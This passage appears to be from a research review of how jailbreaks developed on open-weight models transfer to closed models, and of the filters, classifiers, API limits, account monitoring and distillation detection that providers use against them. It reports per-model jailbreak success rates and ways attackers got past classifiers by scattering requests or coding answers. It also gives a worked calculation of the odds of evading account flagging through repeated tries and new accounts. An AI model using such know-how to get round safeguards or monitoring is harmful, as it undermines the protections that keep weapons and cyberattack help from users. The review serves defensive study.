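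Each model received 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, both on their own and inside the template. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions, and only a perfect score counted as a success. Where possible, Barton-Cooper tested each model with reasoning off or at its minimum, and again with reasoning set high. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Success with reasoning off or minimal | Success with high reasoning |
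|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 20.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 13.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 0% | 0% |

The prompt succeeded on at least 84% of requests with nine models, five open and four closed. So one readable prompt can work against models from several developers, including closed ones, without being adapted to each one. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok models. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or wrong, but the biologist judged that they gave extensive, usable detail on high-risk subjects.

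The results also show that an attacker could have learned little about closed models by testing the prompt on an open one. The prompt worked almost every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its success on closed models ranged from 0% to 100%. Model age explains part of that range, since the prompt always worked on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never worked on three newer Claude models. An attacker who tested it on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead would have expected less success, but still too much on the newer Claude models and too little on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

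Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer to this prompt, although FAR.AI found hundreds of other universal prompts that worked on it. A developer can block one attack, or one family of attacks, and leave the model open to others, so a low transfer rate for a single prompt is weak evidence that a model is secure.

Some of the models also answered plain requests. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked directly, mostly by treating the information as public knowledge, but answered none when they were placed inside the jailbreak template.

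Barton-Cooper began reporting the prompt to developers in September 2025. Some fixed the weakness, but others released new models without fixing it. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, sent only an automated reply to a report that included evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Later Grok models resisted the prompt much better, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed that the report was the reason.

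A prompt that works on several companies' models complicates disclosure, because every affected company needs to hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers had to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether those agreements let a researcher warn a second company about the same prompt. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly allows this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

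### Public competitions

Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a research team can. Gray Swan, a security company, pays people to break models without telling them which ones they are attacking. By December 2026 it had run 19 contests with 8.5 million conversations, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% succeeded, and roughly three quarters of the participants never broke a model. In a November 2026 contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

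These rates mostly measure direct attacks, since participants write to the target and can learn from its replies. The clearest public-contest result on transfer is still the one Hofer and colleagues cite, in which 95 prompt injections from an open Qwen model failed on every closed model. Attacks that first succeed on a closed model might transfer more easily to others.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests to test new models. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 tries for a 50% chance of at least one chemical break on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. One break is far less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be used to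 update FAR.AI's. But any successful attack that came from a contest on earlier models is an example of transfer.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one of the contests with Gray Swan. Davies compared the results with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He credited the larger improvements to deliberate work by the companies, such as extra training and separate classifiers. If he is right, an open model as capable as a closed one could still be a poor model to practise attacks on, because it would lack the closed model's defences.

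Red-teaming contests now focus more on agents. Kahn (2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The contests' results could show whether prompt injections transfer between agents as readily as readable jailbreaks do between chatbots.

### Shared weaknesses and the use of open weights

The most direct claim that surrogates work in practice comes from Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive. In September 2026, he discussed jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that, according to the episode summary for CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson has unusually wide experience of such attacks, so the claim deserves some weight, but the summary gives no models, dates or success rates. He may also have had in mind the results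 of the 2023 suffix paper, which he wrote with Zou and others, and suffixes have transferred much less well in more recent tests.

Most of the other evidence from deployed systems shows that models share weaknesses, but not that attackers use open weights to find them. Barton-Cooper's prompt needed no access to weights. FAR.AI's techniques came largely from forums, code collections and published research. In another test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In each case, the attack could spread because people shared or reused text.

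Shared weaknesses make surrogate attacks possible, because an attacker could find prompts on an open model that also work on a closed one. They also reduce the need for an open model. If a prompt that works on one closed model often works on another, an attacker can develop prompts on the less protected closed model or copy one that someone else has already tested.

None of the tests described here made the comparison needed to measure what open weights add to an attack. Researchers would have to give two groups of attackers the same time, budget and closed target, and let only one group prepare on open models. They would also have to record how many attempts each group made on the target and how many accounts it lost.

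### Evidence of real use

People misuse jailbroken models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They mention no open surrogate in either case, but their article is about disclosure and doesn't try to trace how attackers develop their prompts.

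OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on misuse, but they could easily miss this kind of attack. A provider's records cover only what reaches its own systems, and a readable jailbreak developed on an open model would look the same as one written by hand or copied from a forum. If the jailbreak got past the filters on the first attempt, the provider might not notice it, so its reports would tend to contain the clumsier attacks.

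Some attacks would leave clearer signs than others. A gibberish suffix is easy to notice, and investigators could check whether it also works on a particular open model. An altered image is harder to spot. With prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, so searching for suspicious customers would lead investigators to the wrong person.

Even a provider that discovered a surrogate attack might not publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer, which gives companies a reason not to respond to reports of those risks. The best evidence might come from a seized computer or a leaked conversation, where investigators could see the failed attempts on the open model as well as the final prompt.

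## Filters and other safeguards around the model

An attacker with an open-weight surrogate can check whether a prompt makes that model comply. They usually can't check whether the prompt will get past the provider's private filters, because the surrogate imitates the closed model but not the software around it. This is the main reason a safeguard can stop an attack that works on a surrogate.

Suppose an attack transfers to a closed model with no filter 30% of the time, and a filter lets through 5% of attacks. If getting past the filter and working on the model are independent, the attack succeeds against the filtered model 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the time.

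Passing the filter and transferring may not be independent. If all the attacks that pass the filter also transfer, the success rate is 5%, and if none do, it is zero. Readable prompts could raise the rate, because they transfer better than gibberish and look more like ordinary text to a filter. Disguises could lower it, because hiding a request from a filter often makes the model worse at answering it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with two disguises of a kind that had got past Anthropic's filters. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% under the two disguises. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find ones that reduce accuracy less.

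### Detecting improbable text

The simplest filters look for text that people would be unlikely to write. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built one by counting how often each word-piece follows another in about a trillion word-pieces of ordinary writing and code. For a stretch of eight word-pieces, w₁ to w₈, the score is

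perplexity = [1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇)]^(1/7)

where P(w₂|w₁) is the estimated chance that w₂ comes after w₁. Common phrases score low and gibberish scores high. The filter rejects a prompt if any stretch scores above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

At that setting, the filter stopped nearly all suffixes made with the 2023 method or with a stronger method based on random search. It had little effect on attacks that keep their text readable.

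However, an attacker who expects such a filter can restrict the search to text that passes it. With this restriction, the random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, down from 90% without a filter. Across ten open models and a larger set of requests, its average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%. These were direct attacks on models the researchers could run themselves. Boreiko and colleagues also tried filter-adapted attacks on three GPT models and three large open models, and report that transfer remained high for most of them however strict the filter was. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the provider's filter, because anyone can build a similar one from public text.

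A stricter threshold helps, but it blocks more harmless requests. When the filter rejected 5% of ordinary text, the adapted attack could not easily exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. Even the lenient setting worked badly in some languages. It rejected 0.3% of requests in English, but 29.0% of the same requests in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean.

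### Rewording and random changes

Gibberish suffixes are also fragile. *SmoothLLM* (2023) showed that inserting 10% more characters at random into a suffix, or scrambling a tenth of it in one stretch, could cut its success rate to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and combines the model's responses. Ordinary requests usually still work with a few typos, but so do readable jailbreaks.

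A later method, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases, summarises or translates the copies instead. According to the survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), this also protects against some readable attacks, including PAIR. It probably works best when a jailbreak depends on its exact wording, since a misleading story would still be misleading after a faithful paraphrase.

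*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on three small open models, using 100 harmful requests. The table shows success rates for two of the attacks, averaged across the three models. AutoDAN is an attack designed to keep its text readable. Llama Guard and WildGuard are open-weight models that label text as safe or harmful.

| Defence | Suffixes made with the 2023 method | AutoDAN | Average added delay |
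|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 46% | None |
| Improbable-text filter | 5% | 46% | 0.1 seconds |
| Random changes (SmoothLLM) | 4% | 38% | 38.8 seconds |
| Llama Guard, reading the prompt | 12% | 31% | 0.4 seconds |
| WildGuard, reading the prompt | 0% | 2% | 2.3 seconds |

The improbable-text filter did nothing against AutoDAN. Random changes to the prompt helped against AutoDAN on only one of the three models. SmoothLLM's delay of more than half a minute would be hard to accept in a chatbot.

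The comparison doesn't show how many harmless requests each defence blocked, so WildGuard's rates could be low partly because it is strict. In a separate test, *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter for improbable text blocked 12% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 2 blocked 2%.

### Anthropic's input and output classifiers

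Classifiers that check the model's answer are well suited to stopping transferred attacks. Even if nobody understands why an adversarial suffix works, the answer it produces still looks like harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and used language models to generate training examples from it. It then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The second reassesses the answer after each new token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

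Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make the guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and told them how the system was designed. They spent more than 3,000 hours, and probably closer to 4,700. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine described one that got answers to more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

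Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, and this one faced only an automated test.

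In another experiment, they replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against the model with different layers of protection. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time without safety training and 14% with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. Safety training, which a surrogate can imitate, therefore stopped few of the prompts, and the private filters stopped nearly all the rest. The sample is somewhat biased towards this result, because the participants had written their prompts for a model that already had safety training. Many had also softened their questions so much that even the version without safety training gave few harmful answers.

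Attackers later got around this design by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce the computation this takes, they added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

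In the final version, a linear probe screened traffic first. A probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes, so running it adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

People attacked all four systems to get answers to eight weapons questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

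| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. If the original design still added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model, the final one would add less than 1%.

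Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement. Their own updated version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

The gain in security is also uncertain. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Participants also found no jailbreak against the third system that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

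The probe has another advantage against surrogate attacks, because it reads the closed model's internal activations and outsiders have no copy of these to practise on. On a collection of past jailbreak attempts, its scores also agreed less with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A filter that makes different mistakes adds more protection than another of the same kind, which tends to miss the same attacks.

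These classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon, so they are not designed to stop many of the requests in the transfer experiments, such as those about fraud or hacking.

### Defences that use transfer

If jailbreaks transfer between models, a provider can try each prompt on a small model first. Cai and colleagues tested this using "draft" models with about 125 to 135 million weights. The draft model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 2 checks them. If it flags more than 15% as unsafe, the system rejects the prompt before it reaches the main model.

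This reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, compared with showing Llama Guard 2 the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for suffixes made with the 2023 method but less than 8% for AutoDAN, whose prompts transferred less well to the small models. The approach is therefore better at catching attacks that work on many models than attacks tailored to their target, which makes it particularly useful against surrogate attacks. But draft models this small have had little or no training to refuse, so some of the warnings may occur because the models answer any harmful request.

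The method rejected about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. That is 40 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, although the two tests used different prompts and Anthropic's classifiers cover fewer topics. Cai and colleagues did not test an attack that fools the main model while keeping the draft answers safe, but they argue that it would be hard because the two models split text into pieces differently.

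A second approach changes the model so that it no longer shares the weaknesses of related public models. TrapSuffix retrains a small part of an open model so that automated searches for suffixes either get stuck or drift towards rare "trap" strings that the defender can recognise. Suffixes made on the public versions of three small models had a success rate of zero on the retrained versions. This could help a company that builds a private product from an open-weight model, since attackers can download the original.

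The scoring makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it counts a successful jailbreak as stopped if the suffix contains a trap string. The main test used five attacks on three retrained models, for a total of 1,500 attempts. About 8% of them (124) produced harmful answers, compared with 53% without the defence. In 109 of those 124 cases, the suffix contained a trap string, so the official success rate is about 1%. (The paper's abstract gives a rate below 0.01%, apparently because a proportion of 0.01 was mistaken for a percentage.) Under the paper's rule for setting the threshold, up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could also contain a trap string, so a provider couldn't safely block every prompt that has one.

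Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew every trap string, and none succeeded. But this test used only 25 requests and one attack method, which had succeeded on just 16% of requests in a similar test without the defence. The researchers say readable jailbreaks are outside the scope of their work.

Retraining the open models did little to make them less useful as surrogates. The average success rate of suffixes made with them on three closed models from Google and OpenAI stayed at 10.3% for Qwen, fell from 15.0% to 10.7% for Llama and rose from 2.0% to 3.7% for Vicuna. An attacker could also use the original weights instead of the retrained ones.

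### When attackers adapt

Most of these results come from attacks that the researchers did not adjust to the defence, and such tests can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences and used plenty of computing power. Attack success rates against most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

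Two defences that emphasise the user's real instructions allowed as few as 1% of the prompt injections in a standard collection, but more than 95% of those adapted to get past them. A model trained to resist injections allowed 2% of the standard injections and 96% of the adapted ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every task.

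Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only that it can handle those attacks and perhaps similar ones. Real attackers change their approach when something fails. Anthropic's bounty programmes are more convincing than its automated test because participants could see what the system blocked and try something else.

Surrogate attacks fall between the two kinds of test. If an attacker develops a prompt on an open model and sends it once to a closed one, the prompt is a fixed attack against the private filter, so its success rate may be as low as those measured for fixed attacks. To do better, the attacker has to learn how the filter responds, either by sending attempts to the provider, which may be monitoring the account, or by practising on something that behaves like the filter.

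### Altered images

The defences above offer much less protection against altered images. An output classifier can still catch a jailbreak image, because it checks the model's answer regardless of how the request was delivered. Some participants in Anthropic's first programme tried putting text in pictures, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate success rate for this.

Images that only make a model misdescribe them are harder to catch, because the descriptions are usually harmless and filters that flag improbable text don't apply to pixels.

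Researchers have tried to protect image classifiers for more than a decade, with limited success. According to Nasr and colleagues, attackers learned to fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. Training a model on altered images has protected it meaningfully only when developers kept searching for new alterations during training, and only against the kinds they searched for. None of the studies discussed here tested such training on a current closed model.

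### Open-weight safeguards as stand-ins

Companies also publish the weights of some safeguard models, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. An attacker could use one of these as a stand-in for a private filter.

The most direct evidence comes from *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an attack developed without any access to the target's layered filters succeeded on 33% of a set of especially harmful requests. The filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products. But the target was an open Qwen model guarded by other open-weight models, so the result doesn't show that attacks transfer to a private filter.

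Nasr and colleagues attacked a private filter, Google's Model Armor, and succeeded more than 90% of the time when it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, their search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, so they attacked the filter directly rather than transferring an attack from an open safeguard.

Attacks that get past one safeguard may fail against another, because safeguards can differ a great deal. In Du and colleagues' comparison, 31% of AutoDAN attacks succeeded with Llama Guard in place and 2% with WildGuard. If both filters were tested on the same prompts, WildGuard must have stopped at least nine in ten of those that got past Llama Guard. McKenzie and colleagues found that a general-purpose Gemma 2 model, given instructions and a few examples, worked better as a filter than ShieldGemma, which Google had built from the same model. A provider's private classifier,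 trained on the provider's own data, could differ from the public ones at least as much as they differ from each other.

That protection disappears when a company puts an unmodified, published filter in front of its chatbot. Anyone can download an exact copy of the filter and practise attacking it, even if the chatbot itself is closed.

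## Limits on what the API reveals and how it may be used

Besides filtering prompts and answers, providers limit what outsiders can see and control through the API, how many requests they can send, and who can use a model. These limits make it harder to search a closed model directly for weaknesses, but they do less against an attack that someone has already finished on an open model, which the provider doesn't control.

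### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities along with the text. The probabilities help an attacker because they change before the answer does. If rewording a request raises the chance of a helpful opening from 0.1% to 1%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but the attacker can see that the rewording helped.

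Some APIs have also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep an answer in a fixed format. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined this feature with token probabilities to recover the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. The last layer turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for each token. The researchers also worked out the length of that list in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layers of those two versions would cost up to $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

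The stolen layer would not have helped much with a surrogate attack, because a gradient for the input depends on every layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract any layer but the last. They also recovered that layer only up to an unknown mixing of its numbers, which is also how the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof differ. The result mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a deployed language model of this kind.

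Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI stopped giving customers probabilities for the text of their prompts.

It is less clear how much providers reveal now. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers return only the probability of the token the model chose, and no longer let customers adjust tokens. But *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented options for getting up to 20 probabilities per token from OpenAI and Google, and up to five from Alibaba. Access probably varies between a company's models, since Chlenski and colleagues could not get the probabilities they needed from the GPT-5 family.

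Ellis and colleagues used response times and just one probability per token to estimate the size of 32 open models. Their estimates of the internal list's length were off by 23% on average. Given an accurate length, their estimates of total size were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion weights. For models with billions of weights, the method needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million. Knowing a model's approximate size is also of little use for writing a jailbreak.

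Hiding probabilities also hinders outsiders with good intentions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used probabilities to detect when a provider had changed a model without announcing it. Researchers who can't detect such changes may not know whether an attack stopped working because of a patch, a new model or chance.

### Control over the answer

Anthropic used to let customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, which Claude then continued. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping introductions and enforcing a format. An attacker could also write an opening that agreed to help, which the 2023 suffixes were designed to make a model produce.

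According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the feature on 5 February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 launched without it in June. The notes don't give a reason, so security may not have been the motive. The change broke some ordinary software. In *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user reports that a tool could no longer create files with Claude, apparently because it relied on this feature. The tool still worked with Gemini.

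Providers have also withdrawn settings that control how random the answers are. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and several later models reject any value except the default. OpenAI's reasoning models reject such settings too, according to a user in *Are o3, o3-mini and o3 deep search really available to API users?*. Carlini and colleagues had warned that leaving these settings unrestricted could leak probabilities. Without them, researchers lose a way to make their results more repeatable.

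Fine-tuning gives outsiders much more control. A customer supplies examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the API without seeing its weights. Harmful examples could weaken the model's refusals, just as further training does with an open model. A provider can screen the examples, test the finished model or not offer fine-tuning on its newest models, but each measure makes the service less useful to companies with specialised needs. Some customers had used token adjustment to imitate fine-tuning, so restricting both would affect them twice.

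### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps could show an attacker which part of a prompt the model flagged as suspicious. They are also useful for training another model.

Anthropic has gradually shown less of its models' reasoning. Starting with the Claude 4 models in May 2025, the API returned a summary by default. Claude Fable 5 returns a summary only if the customer asks for one, and never returns the full text. Anthropic also introduced a category of refusal for requests that break its rules against reverse engineering or copying the model's outputs. In September 2026, it resumed charging customers for these refusals because it had measured few false positives. Google usually summarises Gemini's reasoning too, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

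These restrictions leave outside researchers with less evidence of how a model reached its answer. They also don't affect the open surrogate model, where the attacker can still read every probability, write the start of the answer and see all the reasoning. Making a direct search harder may even make the surrogate route more attractive.

### Rate limits and account monitoring

Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, so they mainly slow down searches for attack prompts that query the closed model. The search behind *ContextualJailbreak* ran on an open model, and each closed model received only 40 finished prompts. A limit low enough to stop 40 prompts would make an API useless to most businesses. Competition also pushes limits up, and Anthropic raised them across its API in June 2026.

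Account monitoring can still matter, because even a few attempts may give an attacker away. Suppose that each prompt has a 2% chance of success and that the attacker makes 40 independent tries. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Now suppose that each try also has a 10% chance of being flagged, whether or not it succeeds, and that a flag ends the attacker's access. The chance of an unflagged success on any one try is 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. The chance that the try fails without a flag, so that the attacker can continue, is 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. Over 40 tries, the chance of an unflagged success is

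0.018 × (1 − 0.882⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.882) ≈ 15%

More tries would hardly help, since the chance of success never rises above 15.3%. The provider would flag an account after about ten tries on average.

The calculation assumes that both chances stay the same on every try and that the provider acts immediately. In practice, attackers learn from their failures, and a provider may take days to review a flag. An attacker also keeps any answer they have already read, even if that try is flagged. If flagged successes count too, the attacker's chance rises to about 17%.

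New accounts weaken the result much more. If the attacker can open five accounts, each allowing up to 40 tries, and the provider doesn't link them, the chance of an unflagged success on at least one is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, roughly the same as without any monitoring.

Attackers can also improve their odds by preparing offline. A prompt with a 30% chance of transferring and the same 10% risk of being flagged has a 27% chance of succeeding unflagged on the first try, compared with 15% from sending 40 weaker prompts. Monitoring is therefore more effective against attackers who have to experiment on the target than against those whose surrogate model predicts the target's behavior well.

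Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and its successors to accept 30 days of data retention unless it expressly permits an exception. Stored records let a provider look for patterns that no single request reveals, but they also expose confidential work. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) warns that monitoring raises privacy concerns and that false alarms can disrupt legitimate customers. It recommends human review and a clear way to appeal. In October 2026, Anthropic gave companies that resell access a way to identify their end customers, so that it can ban one customer instead of the whole company.

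In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had "mixed success" and that stricter prevention makes the products harder to use.

Monitoring customers offers little protection against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. A provider can instead limit what the agent can do. Since October 2026, one of Anthropic's agent services has opened only web addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as the user's messages or search results. It refuses addresses that Claude has composed, which blocks one way of stealing data. This limit works equally well whether or not the injection came from a surrogate, and nobody has to recognise the attack.

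### Distillation campaigns

An attacker can use distillation to make an open model a closer copy of the target, which improved transfer in Angell and colleagues' experiments. But this version of the surrogate route needs many queries to collect the target's answers, which gives the provider a chance to notice.

Providers have reported large distillation campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they wanted to copy Claude's abilities in areas such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, but did not accuse them of building surrogates for attacks.

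Google and OpenAI made similar accusations the same month. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories. The News reported that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees access its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

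Later reports from Anthropic describe larger campaigns. Lawfare covered a letter the company sent to US lawmakers, and the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd covered Anthropic's September figures.

| Reported by | Attributed to | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
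| Google, February 2026 | Not named | More than 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, letter covering 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, more than 25,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026, covering May to July | Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges, more than 3,500 accounts |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. The growth may partly reflect better detection, but it suggests that the measures Anthropic announced in February did not stop distillation.

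Limits on single accounts don't work well. The accounts in the February figures averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which many ordinary customers would exceed. Anthropic instead found the campaigns by linking accounts through shared payment methods, matching internet addresses, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts aimed at the same few skills. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

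Providers sometimes detected campaigns early. Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google's systems recognised the campaign against Gemini in real time and protected the model's full reasoning.

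Anthropic responded to distillation by building classifiers to recognise it, strengthening its checks on the types of account that distillers used most and sharing information with other laboratories. Google disables accounts and can change its answers so that a model trained on them performs worse. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) named six Chinese companies and advised providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect it.

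Altered answers could be worse for a wrongly suspected customer than a ban, because a banned customer can appeal, while one who receives slightly worse answers may never find out. For example, a safety researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts could look like a distiller, receive altered answers, and publish results that don't describe the model other people use.

These accusations come from competitors and the US government, and Anthropic used its account to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News. Even if all the figures are right, they may be weak evidence of whether providers would notice someone building a surrogate. Angell and colleagues used 52,000 answers, about a third as many as in the smallest campaign Anthropic described. Copying a frontier model closely enough to help an attack might take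 many more, but nobody has published a test of this.

Campaigns to copy a closed model's capabilities could also produce better surrogates by accident. Several of the accused companies release their models' weights. If those models were trained on a closed model's answers, they may resemble it, and an attacker could use them as surrogates without querying the closed model first. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna had come to resemble ChatGPT in this way. None of the accusations includes evidence on whether attacks transfer better from models trained like this.

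### Identity checks and restricted access

The main weakness of monitoring is that users can open new accounts, and identity checks make this harder. According to Singh, in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, OpenAI introduced a check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its most advanced models, and said it would reduce unsafe use. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a person to show a physical government ID from a supported country, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Some services also require official business documents.

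OpenAI staff cannot manually override a failed verification check, although customers keep the access they already had. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer described verifying a personal account and then being unable to verify a long-standing business account. A reply suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days. Rules like these could also exclude independent researchers who live in unsupported countries.

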